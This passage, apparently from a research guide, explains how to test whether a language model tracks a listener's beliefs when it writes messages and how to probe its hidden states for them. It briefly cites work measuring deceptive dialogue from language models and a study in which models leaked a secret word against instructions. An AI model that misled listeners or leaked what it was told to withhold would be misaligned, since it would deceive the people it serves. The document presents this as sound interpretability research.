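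Even a model that always chose correctly for one listener might be adopting that listener's view for the length of the message. To rule this out, the researcher can require one message that sends Ana and Ben to different places. The game Decrypto has a similar structure, and *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts it for language models. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". Each turn, Alice gives public hints to a three-digit code whose digits stand for keywords. For the code 2-3-4, she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Her hints have to let Bob work out the code without letting Eve, who hears them too but doesn't know the keywords, do the same. Alice therefore has to consider what each of them can infer from the same words. The language models tested in 2025 played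 worse than people, and worse than simple programs that chose hints by word similarity.

Eve only has to fail, however, while Ana and Ben must each understand something specific. In the constructed example, the task could read:

> Ana and Ben each know that the meeting will be at either the library or the café. The organiser agreed on the library with Ana and on the café with Ben. Write one message, which both will read, that sends Ana to the café and Ben to the library. Do not name a place or a person.

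The right message is "Go to the other place, not the one we agreed on." If the organiser wanted Ana at the library and Ben at the café, the right message would be "Come to the place we agreed on."

These are disagreement trials, since Ana and Ben expect different places. If the researcher uses only these trials, Ben's belief and destination are always the opposite of Ana's, so a model that used only Ana's belief could produce the right message every time. A probe for Ana's belief would also predict Ben's perfectly if the researcher reversed its output. Adding prompts in which both listeners expect the same place fixes this. No message of this kind can then send them to different places, so the right answer is "I need to write to you separately." The model has to compare the two beliefs to give that answer only when it is right.

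Ana's belief, Ben's belief and Ana's destination can combine in eight ways (Ben's destination is always the other place). "Come to the place we agreed on" is right in two of them, "Go to the other place" in two, and "I need to write to you separately" in four. Each answer is right equally often whichever place Ana expects, and the same goes for Ben, so the planned answer still carries no information about either belief alone.

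Success at this task would be the strongest evidence of the three that the model takes both listeners into account. Failure would be hard to interpret, because the task also requires the model to notice that one phrase can mean two places. Lupu and colleagues distinguish between such causes of failure by also asking the model playing Alice to predict what Eve will guess. If Alice predicts that Eve will guess the code correctly nearly every time, Alice is treating Eve as though Eve knew the keywords. The researcher could likewise ask the model where Ana and Ben would each go after reading a given message.

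### Labelling what the listener believes

Each prompt needs a label that says which place Ben expects. In the prompts so far, this is simply the place he agreed on. When the model has to infer the belief from a sequence of events, there is more than one way to decide. Here is such a prompt:

> On Monday the organiser, Ana and Ben agreed on the café, not the library. On Tuesday the organiser held a call and changed the place to the library, not the café. Ana joined the call. Ben missed the call and has heard nothing about it. On Wednesday the organiser booked the library, not the café, and told nobody.

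The simplest method is to follow the event history. Ben expects the last place he heard from the organiser, the café, and Ana expects the library. A short program can apply this rule to every prompt, which is safer than trusting the labels in existing datasets. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a program to check published sets of test stories. One set, Hi-ToM, contains each question twice, with different instructions, and for 138 of its 600 questions the two copies have different official answers. In another set, ToMi, the program's answers matched the official ones on all 550 questions that the set classes as requiring theory of mind, but on only 68% of the rest.

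A Bayesian listener gives a graded label instead. It holds a probability for each possible place and updates it after each statement. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, use this kind of listener to define how far a speaker has misled someone, such as a buyer asking about a house. The update is

new belief in s ∝ P(a | s) × old belief in s

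where s is a possible state of the world, a is what the speaker said, and P(a | s) is how likely the listener thinks the speaker would be to say a if s were true. The sign ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1. Abdulhai and colleagues assume a naïve listener, who takes any stated fact to be true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small chance of error.

For example, Ana hears both announcements, and ε is 0.05. She starts with no idea where to go, so each place has a probability of 0.5. After Monday's agreement, the café has 0.95 and the library 0.05. On Tuesday the organiser says "library". The library now gets 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the café gets 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Scaled to add up to 1, each is 0.5, so the naïve listener again has no idea where to go, while the event history gives the library. This happens because the formula treats the announcements as conflicting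 reports about a fact that never changed. A listener who understood that the plan had changed would set Monday's announcement aside and give the library 0.95. The researcher has to build the possibility of a change into the listener, or the labels will be wrong wherever someone hears of one.

The event history gives the wrong label in the opposite case. Suppose that Ben is 95% sure the meeting is at the café, hears from an acquaintance that it is at the library, and expects such rumours to be false 20% of the time. The library's weight is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the café's is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, so the library has a probability of about 17%. A rule based on the last thing Ben heard from anyone would label him as expecting the library, but he would probably still go to the café. For the main experiment, it is simplest to leave rumours out and have every listener hear about the place only from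 the organiser.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked a language model to estimate the listener's beliefs from the dialogue. Their measure of deception, based on how much further from the truth those beliefs ended up, correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of how deceptive the dialogues were, higher than the four other measures they tested. This supports the measure of deception, though the people weren't asked what the listener believed. Another problem with using a language model's labels here is that they might share the mistakes of the model under study, and the probe would then score well for reproducing those mistakes.

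Human readers provide an independent but noisy check. In the original study by Trott and colleagues, 1,156 people each completed the last sentence of one story. The researchers excluded 543, mostly for failing questions about where the object had been. The remaining participants gave the answer implied by the event history 82.7% of the time, compared with 55.8% for all participants. Inattention explains some of the gap, but some readers may also have filled in details that the story left open, for example by assuming that Sean noticed the book was missing from the box.

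A reader who knows the whole story also isn't in Ben's position, so it would be better to show one group of readers only what Ben has heard, give them the message, and ask where they would go. If most of them choose a different place from the one the event history implies, the prompt is unclear and the researcher should rewrite it. The event history can then serve as the label for the remaining prompts.

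### How many events a belief depends on

A prompt can appear to require reasoning about Ben's belief even though a single event determines all the answers. If Ben hears the library announced on Tuesday's call and nothing changes afterwards, he and the organiser both expect the library. A model that tracked only the latest announcement would be right about both of them.

You and colleagues measure this with what they call effective order. They take a question about nested beliefs, such as "Where does the organiser think Ben expects the meeting to be?", and split it into successive layers. The outer layer is what the organiser believes about the place, and the next is what the organiser believes Ben expects. For each layer, they find the latest event that settles it. The effective order is the number of different events found:

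r = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}|

Here k is the number of layers, and s₁ to sₖ are the events that determine them. A question has full effective order when r = k, meaning that each layer depends on a different event. You et al. count orders as psychologists do, so the question about the organiser and Ben is second-order.

They applied the measure to the hardest questions in three existing benchmarks. Only 36.2% of the second-order questions in ToMi had full effective order, as did 6.6% of those in ExploreToM and 2.5% of the four-layer questions in Hi-ToM, where the average question depended on about two events. Hi-ToM questions most often fell short because an extra character had witnessed the same event as the others, so including that character added nothing to work out. Others fell short because the events a character missed had not changed the thing in question.

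The organiser's dated prompts can be counted in the same way. Suppose Monday's agreement is on the café and Tuesday's call changes it to the library. On Wednesday, the organiser either books the library as planned or goes back to the café without telling anyone. For messages to Ben, this gives four cases:

| Booked on Wednesday | Ben on Tuesday's call? | Ben expects | Right message | Events needed |
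|---|---|---|---|---|
| library | yes | library | agreed | 1 (Tuesday) |
| library | no | café | changed | 2 (Tuesday, Monday) |
| café | yes | library | changed | 2 (Wednesday, Tuesday) |
| café | no | café | agreed | 2 (Wednesday, Monday) |

Booking the library on Wednesday doesn't count as a separate event, because it doesn't change the place. Going back to the café does count, even though Ben turns out to be right.

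The researcher can write 32 prompts, two for each of the 16 cells, by varying Monday's place, whether Ana joins the call, whether Ben joins it, Wednesday's booking and the addressee. In the eight cells where the addressee expects the wrong place, both prompts need two events. In the other eight, where the addressee is right, one prompt needs two events and the other needs one. The 24 prompts that need two events have full effective order.

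Without Wednesday's change of mind, every listener who joined the call would be right and every listener who missed it would be wrong. The model could then choose the message from the words "joined" and "missed" without considering any place. With the change, joining the call leads to the right belief as often as to the wrong one, so those words alone don't help the model choose.

Full effective order doesn't guarantee that a model uses both events. In the last row of the table, a model that ignored Ben and assumed he knew about the café would still send the right message. Coincidences like this are common in existing tests. In Hi-ToM, 85% of the fourth-order questions have an answer that matches either the answer to a simpler question or the object's actual location. Ben is right in half of the organiser's prompts, so a model that always assumed he was right would score 50%, failing every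 prompt where he is wrong.

HOPTOM, a benchmark by You and colleagues, tests how models perform when every layer depends on a different event. It contains 1,000 questions that they checked for full effective order, with 200 at each level from one layer to five. They asked four models to answer without extended reasoning or a list of options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by number of layers.

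| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

Extended reasoning raised the average a great deal, to 60.5% for four layers and 57.9% for five. Twenty human participants, who couldn't reread the stories, also struggled, answering 58.3% of one-layer questions and 31.7% of two-layer questions correctly.

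The organiser's prompts need at most two layers and have much shorter histories, so these figures don't predict how a model will do on them. But the figures suggest that going from one event to two is difficult even for recent models, and that the researcher should report the two kinds of prompt separately.

A model's score can also depend on whether it is given answers to choose from. When You and colleagues added seven answer options to the 900 questions based on prose stories, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 34.0% to 92.4%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36.2% to 30.0%. The organiser's two messages are also a list of options, so a model might choose the right one partly by elimination. Asking "Where will Ben go?" without options, in a separate copy of each prompt, would show how much the list had helped.

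## Checking that the model can write for the audience

Before training any probe, the researcher should check that the model can choose the right message for Ben. If it can't, a failed probe is no evidence about models that can. A successful probe would be weak evidence too, because the prompt contains Ben's agreement and the probe may have detected only that wording. The balance of messages across the 16 cells also depends on the model choosing correctly.

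### Scoring each cell

An overall score can hide a model's complete failure to write for its addressee. In a hypothetical example, a model always follows the agreement with whichever listener the prompt mentions first, even when it is writing to the other one. Its message is still right when Ana and Ben expect the same place. On disagreement trials, where they expect different places, the message is right only if the addressee was mentioned first. These trials make up half of the prompts, and the model scores 50% on them, the same as guessing, but 75% overall.

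A second model might choose correctly when the listeners agree and really guess when they don't. Its totals would be the same.

| Prompts | Share of prompts | Model that uses the first listener's belief | Model that guesses when listeners disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners agree | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Listeners disagree, addressee mentioned first | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| Listeners disagree, addressee mentioned second | 25% | 0% | 50% |
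| All | 100% | 75% | 75% |

Scores in the 16 cells don't distinguish these two models, because each cell contains both orders and both models score 50% in every disagreement cell. The researcher also has to split each cell by order. The full set of 1,536 prompts has 96 in each cell, so a model that guesses would usually score between 40% and 60% in a cell. The true range is somewhat wider, because prompts that share names and places aren't independent.

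Scoring prompts in pairs also helps. When two prompts ask for a message to Ben and differ only in what he believes, they need different messages, and the model passes only if it gets both right. A model that always sends "Come to the place we agreed on" passes none of these pairs, while random guessing passes a quarter. When the message is to Ana, changing Ben's belief should not change it.

There is no agreed pass mark, so the researcher should set one, perhaps 90%, before looking at any hidden states, and apply it to the lowest-scoring cell rather than the average.

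### Asking about the belief and writing for it

The researcher should also ask "Where does Ben think the meeting is?" This question belongs in a separate copy of each prompt, so that the answer can't influence the message. Models can be far better at one task than at the other. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, measure the difference as

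gap = accuracy on questions about mental states − accuracy on questions that apply them

For the organiser, the first accuracy comes from the direct question and the second from the messages.

SimpleToM is a set of short stories, each with three two-option questions about a character's mental state, what the character will do, and how to judge that behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from 2024, answered 99.4% of the mental-state questions correctly, 28.9% of the behaviour questions and 26.2% of the judgement questions. Its average of 51.5% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, although the model wasn't guessing on any of the three types.

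The gap was much smaller on OpenToM, another set of stories. It was reversed for one model on DynToM, a test that follows mental states over time, where Qwen-2.5-7B did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. A good score on direct questions therefore doesn't predict how good the messages will be, or vice versa. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) reports a related failure in 16 models that handle both images and text. What they expressed about other people's beliefs did not reliably carry over into coordinated action.

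### The curse of knowledge

The prompt states where the meeting will be, so a model writing to Ben has information he lacks. Psychologists use the term "curse of knowledge" for the difficulty of ignoring what you know when reasoning about someone who knows less. A model with this problem would write as though Ben had heard about the booking, so it would do badly in the cells where he is wrong about the location.

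*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests models by having them speak as characters who know less than the prompt contains. In one scene, a character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the model has the character mention the mirror and the warehouse.

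Each of the 480 scenes had a twin that differed only in the hidden object and its place. Zhang counted how often replies mentioned their own scene's fact and subtracted how often they mentioned the twin's. This difference, called "net use", cancels out lucky guesses, because a character who always suggests checking the basement will be right in one twin and wrong in the other. Human annotators agreed with the scoring program on 773 of 782 replies.

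The first study covered speech in a foreign language and English speech that the scene marked as inaudible. Across 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters, net use was 66.7 percentage points for the foreign speech and 72.2 for the inaudible speech. It was still 52.7 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said. The second study added actions the character couldn't see and private messages the character couldn't read. The table gives the second study's results on 96 new scenes with invented characters. It also gives the results for the model that leaked least of the four that Zhang lists separately.

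| What the character could not do | Net use, all 11 models | Net use, Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the speech | 74.7 | 5.5 |
| Understand the language | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| See the action | 60.6 | 16.4 |
| Read the private message | 72.0 | 22.4 |

The leaks affected choices as well as speech. When four of the models had to choose one of two places to search, changing the hidden fact moved their choices towards the matching place by 49 to 63 points.

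Most of the models could state the limits they were ignoring. In the first study, when asked whether the character understood the foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where they answered correctly, net use was 68.4 points, no lower than in the rest. In one reply, a character denied understanding the speech and then gave its topic: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

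Zhang then tried several changes to the prompt. A sentence stating that the character doesn't speak the language lowered net use by 32.7 points, but net use stayed between 39 and 69 for six models. A rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered it by about 20 points, but made the characters use less of the information they were allowed to have. Extended reasoning rarely helped. Asking the model to list what the character could perceive and then answer from the list cut net use by 64.7% on average, but this worked only for models whose lists left out the hidden fact. Net use fell to zero only when Zhang replaced each hidden event with what the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Characters still used what they were allowed to know.

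That remedy isn't available to the organiser, because the model needs to know where the meeting is to tell whether Ben is wrong. Listing what Ben knows is possible, but it states his belief just before the message, where a probe could pick it up from the text.

Playing a character with limited knowledge is also a different task from writing to a listener with limited knowledge. But Zhang also had the model write the character's line as the author of the scene, which is closer to the organiser's task. Net use was only 6 points lower than in role-play. Zhang suggests that fiction may be one cause, since writers often tell readers what the characters have missed.

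The leaks depended heavily on format. Gemma-4-31B's net use of inaudible speech rose from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the scene data changed, and Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 9 to 68 when only the character description changed. The behavioural check therefore has to use the same prompts and layout as the probe, and a second layout is worth testing too.

Counting mentions can also miss leaks. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave seven models a secret word and told them not to reveal it in a story. For five of them, a guesser choosing between two words picked the secret one more often than chance, up to 79.3% of the time. When the models were told to avoid all associations with the word, the guesser did worse than chance on most models' stories, so the avoidance also gave information about the word. The organiser's two fixed messages can't contain such hints, but a researcher who lets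 the model write freely would have to check for them.

### When the answers and the messages disagree

If a model correctly states what Ben expects but sends him the wrong message, the researcher should first ask it where Ben would go after reading each message, to check that it interprets the messages correctly. If its answer is wrong, the error may come from misinterpreting the wording rather than from failing to account for what Ben expects.

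If the answer is right, three explanations remain, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out for this kind of gap. The model may be unable to apply what it knows, it may be able to but not do so unprompted, or it may represent the belief without any connection to its choice of action. A reminder helps to separate the first two. When Saxena and colleagues reminded Llama-3.1-8B of the character's mental state, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. The researcher can likewise add "Ben expects the café" to a copy of the prompt and see whether the messages improve. Saxena and colleagues caution that such an improvement doesn't establish that the model already had all the knowledge it needed. The prompts for the probe must not include the reminder, because it states the answer.

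To separate the third explanation from the others, the researcher has to change the model's hidden states during the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* proposes doing this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. In the organiser task, a model that still sends the wrong messages after a reminder is a poor choice for the main experiment, because even if a probe found Ben's belief in it, the researcher would have no successful messages to explain.

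The opposite result, right messages with wrong answers, could come from a shortcut such as always trusting the first agreement in the prompt. Scores by cell and by order would reveal the shortcut. If the messages are right in every cell and order, the question may be at fault. "Where does Ben think the meeting is?" resembles a classic false-belief test, and models sometimes give the false-belief answer to such questions even when the character knows the truth. Wrong answers would then cluster in the cells where Ben is right. The researcher can ask "Where will Ben go?" instead. If the answers are still wrong, the researcher should give the messages more weight, since the experiment is about writing.

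### Whether the message works for the listener

Besides comparing each message with the right one for its cell, the researcher can give the message to a listener and see how the listener responds. The 2023 reference game described earlier did this with artificial listeners. When the scene was unfamiliar to the listener, a speaker that didn't adapt got the listener to pick the right image 19.1% of the time, little better than guessing. The figure was the same when the speaker adapted to an imagined listener with the speaker's own knowledge, but it rose to 26.7% when the speaker adapted to the actual type of listener.

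The same study trained a probe to predict, from the speaker's hidden state, which kind of scene the listener knew. Before adaptation, the probe did no better than chance. After three rounds of adjustment it was almost perfect, yet most descriptions of unfamiliar scenes still failed. *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* includes adapted descriptions such as "must bookshelves in the salad?", which give some idea of why. A researcher who looked only at the probe would have greatly overestimated how well the speaker adapted.

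The speaker was a small network trained from scratch, so its results are mainly of historical interest. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) also points out that such studies create differences in knowledge between model variants instead of assigning them to people. This matters because success with artificial listeners can fail to carry over to people. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) used feedback from artificial listeners to train speakers based on Molmo, a model that handles images and text. When the artificial listener estimated where people look, the speakers' success with human listeners rose by up to 4.8 points. Another speaker did well with the artificial listener but less well with people. None of these speakers had to adapt to listeners with different knowledge, so the study doesn't directly update the 2023 result.

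### When the audience has a code

A model may fail to write for some audiences because it doesn't know their coded language. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in 56.0% of responses about dogwhistles from formal or offline settings, but in only 29.4% of responses about informal ones from the internet. It did worst on transphobic dogwhistles, possibly because many are recent or use emoji. Still, it gave the covert meaning of 80.3% of all the dogwhistles under at least one of 12 prompts.

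Later models did better, but noticing a dogwhistle was easier for them than explaining it. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) gave four models sentences that might contain a dogwhistle. Without worked examples, GPT-4 was 85.0% accurate at saying whether there was one, 59.8% at identifying it and 54.6% at defining it. Crowdworkers scored 66.8%, 49.0% and 47.3% on the same tasks.

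Context can make up for much of the missing knowledge. In *IYKYK*, a study of extremist slang, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of terms from one misogynist forum when given only the term, and 90.3% when given full instructions and ten posts that used it. Current models also have problems responding to coded language. In *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that ten models gave harmful replies about four times as often to prompts with dogwhistles as to matched prompts with openly offensive terms. This study measured how the models responded to the dogwhistles, not whether they recognised them.

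The organiser's prompt avoids the difficulty by including all the information that gives "the place we agreed on" its two meanings. Knowing dogwhistles is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to pass.

### Choosing the model

Outside researchers can read hidden states only in open-weight models, and these may not be the models that write best for an audience. In Zhang's first study, five of the six proprietary models had net use of at most 9 points in every main condition. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had net use of 26.0 points when the scene listed only the languages the character knew, but this fell to 3.0 points with more reasoning effort. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, had net use of 71.2 points in the same condition. It also scored lower than GPT-6 Sol at every level of HOPTOM.

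Within the Qwen3.5 family, net use rose from 13.9 points in the smallest version to 82.7 in the 9-billion-parameter one, but a larger open-weight model isn't necessarily a better choice. The smallest models may leak less because they use the scene less in general, so a low leak rate should count in a model's favor only if the model also uses the information it is allowed to use.

A sensible approach is to run the behavioural check on several open-weight models and probe those that pass. Gemma-4-31B is a plausible candidate because it had low leak rates in Zhang's second study, but it is sensitive to layout, so it would have to pass on the organiser's own prompts. Extended reasoning should be off, at least at first, because a model that writes "Ben still expects the café" in its reasoning has put the answer into the text.

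It helps to keep one model that fails for comparison. If a probe recovers Ben's belief equally well from a model that writes the right messages and from one that doesn't, the probe's score can't explain the difference between them. The score may reflect the wording of the prompt, or a representation that the failing model doesn't use. The researcher can also run the messages and questions on closed models to see how far the chosen model lags behind them. But even if a closed model made the same choices as the chosen model in every cell, its hidden states could be quite different.

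## Choosing the tokens and layers to read

Once a model sends the right messages, the researcher has to decide which of its thousands of hidden states to give to the probe. That means choosing a token, a layer and a component. The component can be the whole hidden state, called the residual stream because it is a running sum that every layer adds to, or the output of a single attention head. The token matters most because it determines which parts of the prompt the state can reflect.

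### Four tokens in the organiser's prompt

Most current language models work from left to right, so a hidden state can depend only on its own token and earlier ones. Four reading points are worth comparing in the constructed prompt that asks for a message to Ben.

| Reading point | What the state can contain | What a probe could mistake for Ben's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The full stop after the sentence about Ben's agreement | The place Ben agreed on | The wording of that sentence |
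| "Ben" in "Write to Ben" | Whatever the model has linked to Ben so far | His name, or his position as the first or second person mentioned |
| The last token before the message | Everything the model needs to choose a message | The message it is about to send |
| The tokens of the message | What the message means for this listener | The words of the message, if they vary |

At the full stop after Ben's sentence, the prompt hasn't yet given the place the organiser booked, so the probe can't be detecting the world state. But the words "on the café, not the library" come just before the full stop, and the probe could succeed by detecting the order of the two places. When the model has to infer Ben's belief from dated events, his history ends later, at "has heard nothing about it", because what he expects isn't clear until then.

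When Ana's sentence comes first, the full stop after it can be used to check the setup. Nothing up to that point indicates whether Ben agrees, so a probe for his belief should do no better than chance there. If it does better, the prompts are unbalanced or the code is reading the wrong token.

The word "Ben" in "Write to Ben" is the same whatever he believes, so any difference in activations at that token between prompts addressed to him must come from earlier sentences. The token can reflect his beliefs only if the instruction follows the histories, as it does in the organiser's prompt. Comparing activations at "Ana" and "Ben" would mostly show which person the prompt names as the audience.

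The last token before the message is usually part of a marker that opens the model's reply. By then the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to choose its message, so this is a natural place to look for a representation of Ben's belief that it uses to choose. A planned message is also most likely to be represented here, but because the cells are balanced, a linear probe cannot predict Ben's belief from that plan alone.

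The researcher could also create a fifth reading point by adding a sentence that prompts the model to state the belief. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two sets of probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to recover a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. One set read the last token of an added sentence, "I think the [attribute] of this user is", and the other read the end of the user's last message. The probes on the added sentence were slightly more accurate, at 94% to 98% against 91% to 96%. But when they pushed the model's states along each probe's direction, the probes on the user's message changed the model's answers as intended more often, in 93% to 100% of cases against 80% to 93%.

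The result is a reason not to choose a token only because a probe scores well there, although these attributes are audience labels and the model is from 2023. Adding "I think Ben expects the" to the organiser's prompt asks the model for Ben's belief. A good probe score on that added text would show that the model can retrieve the belief when asked, but not that it does so when it writes to him.

### Using the same message for every listener

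If the model writes the message itself, its words differ between prompts, and so do the hidden states at those words. The researcher can avoid this by ending every prompt with the same message, "Come to the place we agreed on". Each word of the message then has the same representation in every prompt before the first layer. Any later difference must have come from the earlier text, through attention.

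The researcher should read the last word, "on", or the full stop after it. At "place", the model has processed only "Come to the place", which could continue in many ways, so it probably has not looked up an agreement yet.

This message is wrong in half of the cells, because Ben expects a different place from the one the organiser booked. The hidden states may encode this mismatch, but it occurs equally often with each of Ben's possible beliefs, so a linear probe can't predict his belief from the mismatch alone.

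The left-to-right rule also provides a negative control, a version of the experiment in which the probe has to fail:

> The organiser has written this message: "Come to the place we agreed on." The organiser agreed with Ana on the library, not the café. The organiser agreed with Ben on the café, not the library.

Here the message comes before the agreements, so its hidden states must be identical whatever Ana and Ben believe, apart from tiny rounding differences. A probe that reads them will give the same output for every prompt and score exactly 50%. If the states differ by more than this, there is a mistake in the procedure. For example, "café" may split into more tokens than "library", so code that counts back from the end of the prompt reads the wrong word.

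The researcher can then repeat the message at the end of the same prompt. Only the second copy can reflect the agreements. This control checks the procedure, but doesn't show whether a difference at the second copy comes from Ben's belief or from the wording of his sentence.

### How a model stores a belief and fetches it later

A model can leave the information about Ben's belief where it first appeared and retrieve it when a later word requires it, instead of carrying it along from token to token. Prakash and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and called it a lookback. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?"

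A lookback works much like a cloakroom ticket. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. It leaves one copy, the address, at an earlier token beside the information it may need later. It carries the other copy, the pointer, to the later token. When the two match, an attention head brings the stored information forward. The match affects the head's attention weight:

attention from t to s ∝ exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d)

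Here t is the later token and s is the earlier one. The head computes qₜ from the hidden state at t, which contains the pointer, and kₛ from the hidden state at s, which contains the address. Both are lists of d numbers. The better qₜ and kₛ match, the more the head takes from s.

In the stories, the reference information is the marks for first and second described earlier. The model answers the question about Bob in these steps:

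| Layers | Token | What the model does there |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Bob" and "bottle" | Marks each as the first of its kind |
| 33–38 | "beer" | Stores copies of Bob's and the bottle's marks beside the drink's own mark |
| By 34 | The last token of the prompt | Receives the marks of the character and container in the question |
| 34–52 | The last token of the prompt | Holds the mark of the matching drink, "first", but not yet the word |
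| 52–56 | The last token of the prompt | Uses that mark to fetch the word "beer" |

Prakash and colleagues tested the steps by replacing hidden states in one story with states from a matched story, a method called interchange intervention. Each test used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly. When they replaced the state at the last token after layer 56, the model gave the other story's drink in every case. Between layers 34 and 52, the same replacement transferred only the mark, so the model named whichever drink had that position in its own story.

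To study how the model binds characters to drinks, the researchers reversed the order of the two sentences in the matched story. They then replaced the states at "beer" and "coffee" with the states at the same words in the reversed story. This kept the words the same but changed the binding marks, and the model answered with the wrong drink. The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38.

Another test supports the claim of two copies. The researchers replaced the states at the character and container tokens with states carrying the opposite marks. This had little effect on the answer, as expected if the address and the pointer both change and still match. When they made the same replacement but held the states at the drink tokens fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the model chose the other drink. This worked in layers 20 to 34.

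Visibility between the characters adds another lookback. The right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown" if Bob can't see what Carla does, but "coffee" if the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions". The researchers copied states from versions where Bob can see Carla's actions into versions where he can't. Copying only the states of the visibility sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and copying only those of the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Neither was enough alone in the layers between, but copying both worked from layer 10 onwards. This is what a lookback predicts, since changing only the address or only the pointer leaves them mismatched. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model fetches the mark of the character being observed.

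They found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and preliminary signs of it in the stories that Zhu and colleagues used. In those stories, the mechanism appeared in similar layers, but the model stored the marks in quite different parts of the hidden state. A linear probe trained on one set of stories could therefore fail on the other, even if the model uses the same mechanism for both.

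### Why finding nothing at one token proves little

Suppose a model handles Ben's agreement the way Llama handled Bob's beer. "Café" in Ben's sentence would carry Ben's mark, and "Ben" in "Write to Ben" would carry the same mark but no information about the café. At the last token, the middle layers would represent the place's position in the order of places, not the place itself. Because the researcher has balanced that order, the position doesn't correlate with "café", and a linear probe for the place would score 50% even though the model was tracking what Ben expects.

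One remedy is to train a second probe at the same token to predict whether the opening sentence named Ben's place first or second. But the model may never represent the place at the last token, because it can choose between the two messages using only whether Ben's place matches the booking.

Steele and colleagues found a component at the end of a question that selects between belief and fact but doesn't contain the answer. When they copied it from a prompt about a different object and colour, the model switched from the real colour to the believed one, but it always gave the believed colour from the prompt it was answering. A researcher who looked for the colour only in that component would miss it.

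A good score at one token can also mislead, because the information there may not be in a form the model can use. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 models worked examples of a task, such as finding antonyms. Linear classifiers could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from hidden states at tokens throughout the examples. The researchers then copied hidden states into a prompt with no examples to see whether the model would do the task. States from the colon just before an answer often worked, but those from most other formatting tokens did not.

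Before probing, it helps to find out which sentences the model's choice depends on. You et al. tested this in Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B by blocking attention from the question and answer tokens to one paragraph of a story at a time. For correct answers, hiding the paragraph that settled the question lowered the log-probability of the answer by 16.7 nats in Gemma and 12.1 in Qwen. (A drop of 12 nats divides the probability by about 160,000.) Hiding a paragraph that settled only an outer layer of the question lowered the log-probability by 0.5 nats or less.

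Many wrong answers depended on a paragraph that settled a simpler question than the one asked. When a model gave the answer to the simpler question, hiding that paragraph had the largest effect in 81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen. A probe at the end of Ben's history might therefore recover his belief perfectly even when the model used Ana's history to write its answer. You et al. also traced how changing one person in a question with three nested beliefs affected the answer. The information moved directly from that person's name to the last token, with little passing through the other names. This is a reason to read both the addressee's name and the last token, though it doesn't rule out other representations in between.

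If a probe fails at one of the four reading points, this shows only that it could not recover the place from that token at that layer. The case against a representation is stronger if probes fail at all four points, across all the layers, in a model whose messages are right.

### Which layers to read

Published results differ on which layers are best, partly because they come from different tokens and tasks. Zhu and colleagues got their best results from the middle layers. *CoSToM* (2026) tested how well negotiators' beliefs, desires and intentions could be reconstructed from Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, and found this information mostly in the shallowest layers, around 0 to 3. In Chen and colleagues' study, accuracy generally rose with depth.

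A high score in the first few layers calls for caution, because the model has had little opportunity to combine information from different sentences. Chen and colleagues took the rise in their scores as a sign that their probes were not just picking up the text of the conversation. If a probe for Ben's belief were already perfect at layer 1, it would be as suspect as the one that Steele and colleagues trained to recognise clauses about belief. Scores that start at 50% and rise in the middle layers would be more interesting, but they could still come from a model that simply copies "café" forward.

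The lookback results also show why reading a single layer is a poor choice. At the last token, Llama represented the drink's position up to layer 52 and the drink itself only after layer 56. A researcher who read layer 45 would have missed the drink, and one who read layer 70 would have seen a state much closer to the model's answer. These layer numbers don't apply to a model with a different number of layers, though the steps may occur in the same order.

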